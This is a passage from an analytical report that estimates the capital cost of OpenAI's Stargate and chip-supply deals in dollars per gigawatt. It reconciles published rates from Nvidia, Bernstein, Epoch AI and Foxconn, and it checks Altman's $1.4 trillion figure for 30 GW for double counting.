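# Costing Stargate and OpenAI's multi-gigawatt compute deals by dollars per gigawatt

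## What a dollars-per-gigawatt figure counts

Since January 2025, OpenAI has announced agreements for data centers and chips and stated their size in gigawatts. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, and here it measures how much power a data center, or the equipment in it, can draw. Many of the agreements came with no price, or with a price for only part of the work. Analysts, journalists and the companies estimate the missing costs by multiplying the number of gigawatts by a rule-of-thumb figure, most often $50 billion. That figure represents the all-in capital cost per gigawatt, which is the up-front cost of chips, networking, buildings, power and cooling equipment, and land, divided by capacity. Published estimates of it range from about $30 billion to $60 billion.

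Oracle, a cloud provider, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, are OpenAI's main partners in Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centers. Either Oracle or SoftBank will own the hardware at each of the seven sites described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Developers such as Crusoe and Vantage construct the buildings, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom supply chips, and CoreWeave rents out computing capacity. All of these companies quote power because, as Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) explains, the electricity a site can draw limits the computing it can deliver. A site's power supply also outlasts its chips. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August 2026 because its fiscal year runs ahead of the calendar, finance chief Colette Kress described an OpenAI site in Ohio that could go through several generations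 of hardware in 20 years. OpenAI also set its own target in power, 10 GW in the United States by 2029, and reported passing it in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

### What the money buys

Roughly three-fifths to two-thirds of the money goes on chips, servers and networking. The investment research firm Bernstein worked this out from the price of a GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack holding 72 Blackwell chips. According to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), Bernstein put the cost at $5.9 million per rack, made up of $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around it. The main processors (GPUs) make up 39% of the total and networking about 13%, while ordinary processors and storage make up only a few percent. Mechanical and electrical systems make up nearly a third, including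 generators and turbines (6%), transformers (5%), backup power supplies (4%) and cooling (4%).

Construction costs cover everything except servers and networking, including land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment. Land is the smallest of these. Vantage's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, covers 1,200 acres, which would cost $1.2 billion even at a deliberately high $1 million an acre, while the whole project is worth tens of billions. Electricity supply affects the total far more. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives $9–11 billion per GW for a typical "powered shell", a finished building without its chips, but reports that Crusoe's chief executive put his company's cost at $19.2 billion per GW including gas plants. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will burn gas on site. A rate that assumes a grid connection, as Epoch AI's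 cost model does, will therefore be several billion dollars per GW too low for those sites.

A dollars-per-gigawatt figure counts only capital spending. It excludes the power bill, which Bernstein puts at about $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt, and it differs from the yearly rent that a tenant such as OpenAI pays.

### Which gigawatt

The same equipment can have several prices per gigawatt, depending on where one measures the power. IT power is the power available to servers and network equipment alone. Facility power also includes cooling, electrical losses and everything else on the site. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that in GB200 systems at peak load, each watt used by the GPUs requires 1.53 watts at the server, because the server also holds other processors and connections. In its estimate, switches and management machines multiply that by 1.14 to give IT power, and cooling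 and losses multiply it by another 1.4 to give facility power. Each watt of GPU power therefore requires 2.44 watts of facility power.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a cost of $44 billion per GW of server power. Its *Methodology* now gives $38 billion per GW of IT power, of which $26 billion buys servers and networking and $12 billion pays for construction. These are essentially the same estimate in different units, because dividing $44 billion by 1.14 to convert from server power to IT power gives $38.6 billion. The 14% difference between the published figures therefore doesn't show that data centers became cheaper. Both documents also give a typical cost of about $30 billion per GW of facility power.

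When a site's overhead is unknown, Epoch AI assumes that facility power is 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for everyone else. At those ratios, $50 billion per GW of IT power is equivalent to $36–42 billion per GW of facility power.

### The published rates

The best-known figure comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* in August 2025, an analyst asked how much of a forecast $3–4 trillion in infrastructure spending would go on computing. Huang put a gigawatt "AI factory" at $50–60 billion and said Nvidia represented "about $35 billion, plus or minus, of that". Two months later, The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* reported, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI executives also estimated about $50 billion per gigawatt.

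More recent estimates fall on both sides of $50 billion. *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, estimates $41 billion for a 1 GW campus, about two-thirds of it for IT equipment. The chairman of Foxconn, which makes AI servers, put a site filled with Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, at up to $47 billion per gigawatt, as Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. By August 2026 Huang was using $60 billion.

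| Date | Estimate | Cost per GW | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Huang, Nvidia | $50–60 billion | Whole site; about $35 billion goes to Nvidia |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI executives, via The Decoder | about $50 billion | AI computing capacity, no breakdown |
| Nov 2025 | Bernstein, via Investing.com | $35 billion | Whole site with GB200 racks; about $20 billion for computing hardware |
| June 2026 | Foxconn, via Mujtaba | up to $47 billion | Site with Vera Rubin racks; about $32 billion for the racks |
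| Aug 2026 | Huang, Nvidia | $60 billion | Whole site; about $40 billion goes to Nvidia |
| Sept 2026 | Van Nieuwerburgh | $41 billion | Whole campus, including power infrastructure |
| Dec 2026 | Epoch AI | $38 billion (IT power); typically $30 billion (facility power) | Whole site, one rate for all chips |

Bernstein's and Epoch AI's estimates are closer than they appear in the table. Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, will have eight buildings with 50,000 Blackwell GPUs each, or about 5,560 racks in total. At Bernstein's $5.9 million per rack, the site would cost about $33 billion. Epoch AI puts the site's planned facility power at 1.2 GW, which is about 0.86 GW of IT power if facility power is 1.4 times IT power. Bernstein's rack price is therefore equivalent to $38 billion per GW of IT power, or $27 billion per GW of facility power. The second figure is almost exactly Epoch AI's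 estimate.

Huang's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. He did not specify IT or facility power, but neither choice closes the gap, since even the higher of Epoch AI's two current rates is $38 billion. Huang and Bernstein disagree mainly about Nvidia's share. Bernstein puts Nvidia's gross profit at about 29% of total spending, on a gross margin of about 70%, which implies Nvidia revenue of some $14–15 billion per GW. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), three months after his original remark, Huang claimed about $30 billion per GW for the same Blackwell generation. Replacing Bernstein's number with Huang's raises the $35 billion total to about $50 billion.

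Bernstein's explanation was that Nvidia was referring to future, more expensive chips. That fits the August 2025 call, where Huang went straight on to describe the six types of chip in a Rubin system. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the $30 billion was for Blackwell. Nvidia's "revenue opportunity" per gigawatt is what it could earn from a customer who buys its processors, networking and all its other products. Many customers buy some of these elsewhere. Nvidia also has an obvious interest in quoting a large number.

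### The Shackelford County site

Vantage's Shackelford campus, the second Stargate site, shows how much a cost estimate can change when someone applies a dollars-per-gigawatt rate without checking whether it refers to IT power or facility power. Vantage is constructing ten buildings there; Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates about 2 GW of facility power, a high ratio of facility to IT power, because Texas summers are hot and closed-loop cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. At $50 billion per GW, the estimated cost of the site is $70 billion using Vantage's figure and $100 billion using Epoch AI's.

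A third capacity figure is for the on-site gas engines, which Oracle (2025) says will power the campus. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists their gross capacity as 2.58 GW. This overstates what the data center can use, because an off-grid site needs engines in reserve. Multiplying 2.58 GW by $50 billion per gigawatt, which gives $129 billion, is therefore a mistake. This mistake is easy to make because Stargate's capacities have been reported in inconsistent units and short reports tend to drop qualifiers such as "gross."

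Adding the cost of the site to the cost of the hardware gives a rough check. CommercialSearch's *Vantage Develops $25B Data Center in Texas* puts the project at $25 billion, which should cover only the site, since Oracle owns the chips. At Epoch AI's $26 billion per GW of IT power, chips and networking would add $36 billion, for a total of $61 billion. At the $40 billion per GW that Nvidia expects to earn from Vera Rubin, they would add $56 billion, for a total of $81 billion. To reach $100 billion, Oracle would have to spend about $54 billion on hardware per GW of IT power, well above Nvidia's figure unless that figure is per GW of facility power. So $70 billion is the safer of the two answers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* gives a lower total, $53 billion, but it prices construction at Epoch AI's standard $12 billion per GW. That comes to about $17 billion for the campus, while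 the developer expects to spend $25 billion.

### Chip generations and memory prices

Shackelford will probably open with Rubin-generation chips, and dollars per gigawatt depend on the chip generation. In August 2026 Nvidia put its revenue per gigawatt at about $18 billion for Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, $25 billion for Grace Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Part of the increase across generations comes from Nvidia lowering its figures for the older chips. In November 2025 Huang had given $20–25 billion for Hopper and about $30 billion for Grace Blackwell. The Vera Rubin figure is 60% higher than the newer Grace Blackwell figure and 33% higher than the older one.

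Foxconn's estimate is higher than Bernstein's because it includes more spending on computing hardware. Bernstein's rate implies about 5,900 Blackwell racks per gigawatt, each with $3.4 million of computing hardware. Foxconn's chairman spoke of 3,557 Vera Rubin racks at $9.1 million each. Fewer racks fit because each draws more power, but total spending on them still rises from about $20 billion to $32 billion. Both estimates leave about $15 billion for the building, power and cooling.

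Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has been "almost flat" over time, so it applies one rate to all hardware. In its Shackelford estimate, it assigns $5.3 billion to each 140 MW building, although it expects the later buildings to hold considerably faster chips.

The two accounts can be roughly reconciled for the generations up to Blackwell. Epoch AI's $26 billion for all servers and networking is close to the $25 billion that Nvidia now gives for Grace Blackwell. Epoch AI measures what chips cost, while Nvidia counts its own revenue, and it has been adding products. Its $40 billion covers the Vera processor, several kinds of networking and a specialized chip from its partnership with Groq. When Nvidia sells a part that the customer used to buy from another supplier, Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt rises, but the customer's total bill may not.

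An allowance of $26 billion is too small for Vera Rubin, whether the equipment is counted as $40 billion of Nvidia products or as Foxconn's $32 billion of racks. Huang also says that the cost of the whole gigawatt, not only Nvidia's part of it, has risen from about $30 billion to $60 billion in five years. Nvidia and Foxconn both sell this equipment, so there is reason to treat their numbers as upper estimates, but a flat rate still looks out of date for sites that open from 2027. A sensible choice is $35–40 billion per GW of IT power for a Blackwell site such as Abilene, and $47–60 billion for a Vera Rubin site. The familiar $50 billion is too high for Blackwell and near the low end of the range for Vera Rubin.

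Rising memory prices push the rate up further. Kress told investors in August 2026 that the increases had exceeded Nvidia's expectations and would continue into 2027. Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall from 75% to 71–72% by the end of its fiscal year, then recover slightly as its own price rises took effect in early 2027. At a 75% margin, $40 billion of Nvidia equipment costs Nvidia $10 billion to supply. If that cost rises by $1 billion, Nvidia can charge $1 billion more and accept a thinner margin, or charge $4 billion more and keep its margin at 75%. Its guidance suggests an increase between the two. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) warns that buyers of AI systems will pay for memory twice, in the accelerator and in the host machine. By November, when Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its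 pricing for the coming fiscal year (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

A gigawatt that costs more may still provide cheaper computing. Nvidia advertises 30 times the throughput per megawatt for Vera Rubin as for the last version of Blackwell, and one thirty-fifth of the cost per token (the unit of text that a model reads or writes). These two figures are unlikely to describe the same workload, because if a megawatt of equipment costs more, the cost per token should fall by less than throughput rises. Epoch AI's site estimates allow a more cautious comparison. Abilene should provide about 0.8 million H100-equivalents (each the peak speed of one H100, a Hopper chip) per GW of facility power and Shackelford about 1.8 million, or 2.2 times as many. The all-in cost per gigawatt rises by about a third from Bernstein's estimate to Foxconn's,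 and by nearly 60% from Epoch AI's to Huang's. The capital cost of a unit of computing therefore falls by between a quarter and two-fifths.

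## Pricing the Stargate, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom announcements

Dividing the dollars in OpenAI's announcements by the gigawatts gives between $9 billion and $67 billion per GW. The figures vary mostly because the dollars pay for different things: whole data centers, several years of rent, shares in OpenAI, or a promise to cover missed payments. Chip prices explain little of the spread.

| Announcement | Stated dollars | Stated capacity | Dollars per GW | What the dollars are |
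|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, full target | $500 billion | 10 GW | $50 billion | Planned investment by all partners |
| Stargate, September 2025 | over $400 billion | nearly 7 GW | about $57 billion | Planned investment, possibly mixed with rent |
| Oracle's part of Stargate | over $300 billion | 4.5 GW | about $67 billion | Five years of payments by OpenAI |
| Nvidia letter of intent | up to $100 billion | at least 10 GW | $10 billion | Investment in OpenAI |
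| AMD | none | 6 GW | – | – |
| Broadcom | none | 10 GW | – | – |
| Ohio guarantee | up to $105 billion | 4.25 GW | about $25 billion | Most that Nvidia would pay if OpenAI defaulted |
| Georgia campus | $30 billion | 3.2 GW | about $9 billion | Probably the site without chips |

### Stargate

OpenAI and SoftBank launched Stargate in January 2025 as a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years, with $100 billion to be deployed immediately. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, as the first equity funders, with SoftBank responsible for the finances, but it gives no figure in gigawatts.

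Stargate's $500 billion target dates from January 2025, and its 10 GW target appeared some months later. In July, Oracle agreed to develop another 4.5 GW, and Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape as Oracle and OpenAI expand massive Stargate* reported that this brought the project past 5 GW of a "10 GW commitment". Dividing the first target by the second gives $50 billion per GW, but this is poor evidence for the $50 billion rule of thumb, because OpenAI may have used that rule to turn $500 billion into 10 GW.

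In September, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters* that the pipeline had reached nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion over three years. This works out to about $57 billion per GW, compared with $50 billion under the full target of $500 billion for 10 GW. If that target still held, the remaining 3 GW would have to cost no more than about $33 billion per GW. That is hard to believe, because later sites will hold newer and more expensive chips.

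The $400 billion total may mix construction costs with rent. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth more than $300 billion over five years for 4.5 GW of computing, or about $13 billion per GW per year. That has to cover Oracle's electricity, staff, interest and profit as well as its buildings and chips. Subtracting Oracle's part from the September totals leaves roughly $100 billion for 2.5 GW, or $40 billion per GW, which is about the all-in cost of a site with Blackwell chips. The match is only suggestive, because the $400 billion covered three years and the Oracle contract covers five.

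$500 billion is a reasonable construction budget for 10 GW. At the rates suggested above for IT power, 10 GW would cost $350–400 billion with Blackwell chips and $470–600 billion with Vera Rubin, and Stargate will use both. The owners of the hardware pay up front, and OpenAI repays them through rent.

### Nvidia's letter of intent

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt came online. OpenAI (2025) expected the first gigawatt, using Vera Rubin chips, to come online in the second half of 2026.

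The resulting $10 billion per GW was an equity investment in OpenAI, though it is sometimes mistaken for the price of a gigawatt. At Huang's figure of $50–60 billion per GW, it would have covered 17–20% of the cost. OpenAI and its partners would still have needed $400–500 billion from elsewhere for the full 10 GW.

Nvidia would have earned its money back quickly. For each gigawatt of Vera Rubin, it expects to sell about $40 billion of equipment, four times its planned investment. At a 75% gross margin, those sales would bring in $30 billion of gross profit, and Nvidia would also own shares in OpenAI. The deal appealed to OpenAI because it must pay for the chips at once, while its customers pay for computing month by month. Goldman reported that Altman told reporters that with Nvidia's support "we can kind of like pay as we go".

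The two companies expected to settle the details within weeks, but they never completed the deal in that form. In December 2025, Kress told investors that it was still at the letter-of-intent stage (Roytburg, 2025). At the end of January, Bloomberg, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that talks had broken down after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns (*Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says*, 2026). Huang then told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). In late February, Nvidia disclosed that it was finalizing an investment but gave no assurance that it would complete it (The Energy Mag, *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales*, 2026).

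The replacement was a $30 billion investment, CTV News reported in March 2026. Huang said the same week that investing $100 billion was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026). Nvidia seems to be paying in installments. In its filing for the quarter to April 26, it reported investing $18.6 billion in all private companies and infrastructure funds combined, so it can't have paid the full $30 billion by then. It also reported commitments to invest another $27 billion.

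The smaller investment did not mean fewer chips. In August 2026, Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 GW of Nvidia equipment through 2030, with a possible expansion to 16 GW, and valued the opportunity at roughly $600 billion. That works out to $50 billion per GW for 12 GW, or $37.5 billion per GW for 16 GW. The lower figure is close to Nvidia's for Vera Rubin, and the higher one is more than Nvidia expects to sell per gigawatt, so the $600 billion very likely includes the expansion.

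### The circular-financing objection

Critics call arrangements like this circular because Nvidia puts money into OpenAI, OpenAI spends it on computing, and much of it comes back to Nvidia as sales. They argue that Nvidia's revenue overstates how much demand comes from outside the AI industry, and that if OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose both sales and the value of its OpenAI shares. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes the feared outcome as a "messy collapse" among companies that are one another's customers, suppliers and investors.

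The objection is weaker than it sounds when measured against Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026 and about $362 billion over four quarters. Even if OpenAI had spent all $30 billion on Nvidia equipment within that year, it would have accounted for about 8% of sales. The share is higher if one counts Nvidia's support for other customers. By July 2026 Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments in many companies, not all of which buy its chips. It had also promised up to $36 billion to rent computing from cloud companies that buy its equipment, an obligation that shrinks as those companies find other customers.

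The worry about dependence has more evidence behind it. In its April filing, Nvidia attributed a "meaningful amount" of revenue to one "AI research and deployment company" that buys cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia did not name the company, but OpenAI uses that phrase to describe itself.

OpenAI says real income will pay for the capacity. When it leased a campus in Ohio in August 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it would fund its payments from revenue, cash flow and capital raised from investors. Using revenue and cash flow would end the circular financing, but raising capital from investors would end it only in part, because Nvidia is one of them.

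### AMD and Broadcom

OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with AMD and Broadcom came with no price. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed to supply 6 GW of GPUs over several chip generations, beginning with 1 GW of MI450 chips in the second half of 2026. OpenAI pays for the chips directly or through a cloud company. AMD said only that it expected tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages as its purchases grow from 1 GW to 6 GW and AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, all the shares together would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. The warrants work like a large rebate, which AMD's shareholders pay for by owning a smaller part of the company. Under Nvidia's letter, the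 supplier would instead have received shares in its customer, but both arrangements help OpenAI afford the supplier's chips.

Broadcom designs chips and networking equipment for other companies. It agreed to develop and deploy 10 GW of accelerators that OpenAI designs, with the first racks due in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029. The companies announced no investment or warrants and disclosed no financial terms.

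Any total for these two deals is therefore an outside estimate. AMD's chips compete directly with Nvidia's, so a fair range for servers and networking is from Epoch AI's $26 billion per GW to Nvidia's $40 billion. Land, buildings, power and cooling add another $12–20 billion per GW, whoever makes the chips. That gives $38–60 billion per GW, or about $230–360 billion for 6 GW, before any gain from the warrants.

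Custom chips could cost much less. If OpenAI's own systems cost about $10 billion per GW to make, as Nvidia's do, and the suppliers took a 50% margin instead of Nvidia's 75%, OpenAI would pay $20 billion per GW. Adding the site gives a low estimate of $32 billion per GW, and a range of $320–600 billion for 10 GW. The low end is optimistic because OpenAI must also pay for the design work, and its chips need the same scarce memory as everyone else's.

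Neither company said whether its gigawatt figure refers to IT power or facility power. If they meant facility power, and that is 1.4 times IT power, both estimates fall by nearly 30%, to about $165–255 billion for AMD and $230–430 billion for Broadcom. Some of the chips may go into Stargate buildings, so adding these estimates to Stargate's $500 billion could count some spending twice.

### The Ohio campus

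In August 2026 OpenAI leased a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around a former uranium-enrichment plant. SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed company, will build, own and operate it under a 20-year lease. OpenAI starts paying only as capacity becomes available, beginning with 800 MW in 2028, and construction should run to 2032.

*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the campus's power supply as its size, but Nvidia (2026) explained that at least 10 GW of new generation will support 8 GW of IT power. At $50 billion per GW of IT power, using 10 GW instead of 8 GW would overstate the cost by $100 billion.

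Nvidia has supplied enough detail to estimate the cost from its parts. It expects $150–200 billion in sales from each generation of chips in the first 4.25 GW, or $35–47 billion per GW. Adding $12–20 billion per GW for the site brings the total to $47–67 billion per GW, or roughly $380–540 billion for all 8 GW. Deutscher put the power plant at $33 billion and the transmission lines at $4.2 billion, which raises the total for the whole project to about $415–575 billion. *Nvidia could invest $250bn in OpenAI's 10Gw Ohio data center* (Udinmwen, 2026) gave a figure of more than $500 billion, in the upper part of that range. The estimate covers only one generation of chips, but the lease is long enough for several.

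OpenAI will not pay for the power plant up front, and SB Energy may not either. According to Axios, US officials say Japan is funding the gas generation under a 2025 trade deal.

Nvidia could have to pay up to $105 billion under its guarantees for the first 4.25 GW, but only if OpenAI defaults. That figure drew the most attention, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, incorrectly reported that Nvidia had agreed to "spend" up to that amount. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares the arrangement to a car lease. If the tenant leaves, the owner finds another tenant or sells, and the guarantor covers only the shortfall.

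The terms limit Nvidia's exposure further. The guarantees cover defined portions of the lease and power payments, according to Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July 2026. They take effect in nine phases as buildings open, shrink as OpenAI pays its rent, and end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* reports that after a default Nvidia could take over the lease, have SB Energy look for another tenant, start a sale, or cover the project's costs for up to a year while it decides.

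Nvidia's guarantee is capped at $105 billion for 4.25 GW, or about $25 billion per GW, but this is not a construction cost. Spread over 20 years, the cap is about $1.2 billion per GW per year, slightly less than Bernstein's estimate for electricity alone. Reports in July had put the guarantee at up to $250 billion, before it was signed in August. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, linked the reduction to investors' worries about circular financing, and Nvidia's shares had fallen about 4.5% during the day on the earlier reports. But the final guarantee covers only about half the campus, so the reduction doesn't clearly show that Nvidia became much more cautious. Nvidia has an option to support the other half, and at the same rate per GW the total would reach nearly $200 billion.

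Huang rejected the charge of circularity here too: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That is true while OpenAI can pay, but the guarantee covers the case where it can't. Nvidia would then lose a major customer, its stake in OpenAI would fall in value, and it would also owe money on the buildings. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for any payments, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI had defaulted on the lease. Nvidia's better argument is that it could find another tenant, since many companies use its chips. That would work if OpenAI lost out to a competitor, but much less well if demand for AI computing fell everywhere at once, which is the situation the critics have in mind.

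### The Georgia campus

The price of OpenAI's campus in Georgia looks far too low. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, put it at $30 billion for 3.2 GW, or about $9.4 billion per GW. Nvidia's equipment alone would cost roughly three to four times as much, so the $30 billion almost certainly excludes the chips. The price per GW is close to other estimates for a site without them. Cleanview's range for a powered shell is $9–11 billion per GW, and Epoch AI's construction rate comes to $8.6 billion per GW of facility power.

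With Vera Rubin chips, the campus would cost $150–190 billion if the 3.2 GW is IT power, or $110–140 billion if it is facility power with an overhead of 1.4. Either way, the full cost is roughly four to six times the headline price.

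## Checking Altman's total of $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a livestream on 28 October 2025 that the company's deals totaled about $1.4 trillion for roughly 30 GW of capacity. The total covered the AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and Oracle deals and others, according to an Axios story reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025). The next day, Altman called the figure a "total cost of ownership" in a post on X, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week* reported. The Verge's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talked about how it will pay for about* quotes a 6 November post that describes "commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years".

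Dividing $1.4 trillion by 30 GW gives about $47 billion per GW. The published rates give totals on both sides of Altman's.

| Cost per GW | Whose rate | Total for 30 GW |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Epoch AI, facility power | $0.9 trillion |
| $38 billion | Epoch AI, IT power | $1.1 trillion |
| $47 billion | Implied by Altman's total | $1.4 trillion |
| $50 billion | OpenAI executives, October 2025 | $1.5 trillion |
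| $60 billion | Huang, August 2026 | $1.8 trillion |

Altman's total is therefore plausible, but like Stargate's $500 billion for 10 GW, it is weak evidence for the $50 billion rule. "Total cost of ownership" also normally includes electricity, staff and maintenance. Five years of electricity at Bernstein's $1.3 billion a year would use $6.5 billion of the $47 billion, leaving about $40 billion for capital costs. That is enough for a Blackwell site but too little for a Vera Rubin one, and most of the 30 GW will open after Vera Rubin goes on sale.

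### Rebuilding the 30 gigawatts

Nvidia's letter of intent covered 10 GW of chips, AMD's agreement 6 GW and Broadcom's 10 GW, for a total of 26 GW. According to The Information, OpenAI also expected to finish 2025 with about 2.4 GW of Nvidia-powered capacity running. Adding this gives about 28.4 GW, which is close to Altman's "roughly 30". OpenAI has not confirmed that Altman reached the figure this way.

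Adding Stargate's 10 GW and Oracle's 4.5 GW to the 26 GW of chips would give 40.5 GW, which is too high because Oracle's capacity is part of Stargate and Stargate's buildings need chips. Goldman (2025) reported in *Meet the power broker of the AI age* that OpenAI would put its AMD chips in Stargate campuses, so at least some of AMD's 6 GW is already counted in Stargate's 10 GW. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that Nvidia is the Ohio campus's exclusive chip supplier, so site and chip capacity overlap there too.

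The mistake appeared as early as September 2025, when experts quoted by Fortune (2025) used a figure of 17 GW to compare OpenAI's plans to the electricity demand of Switzerland and Portugal combined. That figure equals Nvidia's 10 GW plus the 7 GW then planned for Stargate.

OpenAI's own list of partners shows how easily a gigawatt can be counted twice. *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出* (秦, 2026) reports the list in three groups: cloud companies, chip suppliers and data-center developers. Oracle is both a cloud company and a developer, and Amazon is both a cloud company and a chip supplier. One gigawatt can lead to a lease, a cloud contract and a chip order, each announced separately.

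Counting only chips avoids most of this, since a gigawatt of capacity holds one set of chips at a time. The count for 2026 is even closer to Altman's figure. Nvidia now puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 GW, and Amazon is to supply 2 GW of its Trainium chips, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*. With AMD and Broadcom unchanged, the total is 30 GW. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 GW by 2030, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. The match could be luck. Over longer periods, counting chips can also overstate capacity, because new chips that replace old ones in the same building add to orders but may not add capacity.

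OpenAI had secured sites for much less capacity than its chip deals covered. In April 2026, six months after Altman's statement, it had secured a little over 10 GW in the United States, more than 3 GW of it in the previous 90 days. The Georgia and Ohio campuses would raise that to about 21 GW if the April count left them out. OpenAI has also announced projects abroad, but much of the 30 GW cannot have had a site in October 2025.

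OpenAI has disclosed the size of the total, the period it covers and the main partners. It has not disclosed how many of the chips will go into each site, whether the 30 GW is IT power or facility power, or whether that figure includes capacity that was already running.

### Double counting the dollars

The dollar total is harder to check than the gigawatt total because at least two different calculations produce $1.4 trillion. One multiplies the 26 GW of chips by an all-in cost of about $54 billion per GW. It counts each gigawatt once and excludes the cloud contracts, which are only a way of paying for some of the same equipment.

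The other sum starts with the cloud contracts. Oracle's is worth about $300 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft in a restructuring announced on the day of the livestream. Subtracting both from $1.4 trillion leaves $850 billion for 26 GW of chips, or $33 billion per GW, which is believable for chips and networking without a building. But this sum would count some chips twice, because OpenAI's rent to Oracle already covers the chips in Oracle's buildings. The phrase "total cost of ownership" also fits the all-in sum better, though that is weak evidence.

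About half of the total can be matched to signed contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts in November 2026, at face value and including "up to" amounts. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion of this, Microsoft for $250 billion, and CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras for $42.4 billion. The remaining $138 billion equals the value of OpenAI's eight-year contract with Amazon, so the count seems to leave out the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom deals. AIStockWire lists data-center leases separately to avoid double counting, because tenants often resell leased capacity as cloud computing.

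OpenAI may not be firmly committed to even the half of the total it has signed contracts for. It has no public filing, and its suppliers' documents don't disclose whether it can cancel $688 billion of these contracts. It can partly cancel the rest.

### Why OpenAI's bill differs from the capital cost

OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026, and its capital spending for the quarter was $46 million, about a thousandth of the cost of one gigawatt. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) cites The Information for both figures and for about $665 billion of purchase commitments that do not count as debt. Most of these are long-term deals to rent data centers and chips from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon.

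Over a long contract OpenAI will pay more than the capital cost, because its rent also covers the owner's running costs and profit. But if a site opens at the start of 2029, OpenAI will have paid only two years' rent on it by the end of 2030, which may be much less than the capital cost. Adding the owner's capital cost to OpenAI's rent would count the equipment twice.

This division of costs may be changing. OpenAI is developing the Georgia campus itself, and in November 2026 it promised to pay for electricity and related infrastructure at future campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). OpenAI will pay more of the capital cost at those campuses.

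### The Oracle contract

Early reports of the Oracle deal gave a much lower price. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported payments of $30 billion a year for 4.5 GW, or $6.7 billion per gigawatt per year. The article called the whole project "a $30 billion outgrowth" of Stargate, treating one year's rent as the price of the data centers.

The later figure, $300 billion over about five years, doubles that price to $13.3 billion. AIStockWire's ledger still has the contract at about $300 billion, but the price per gigawatt-year is less certain than the total:

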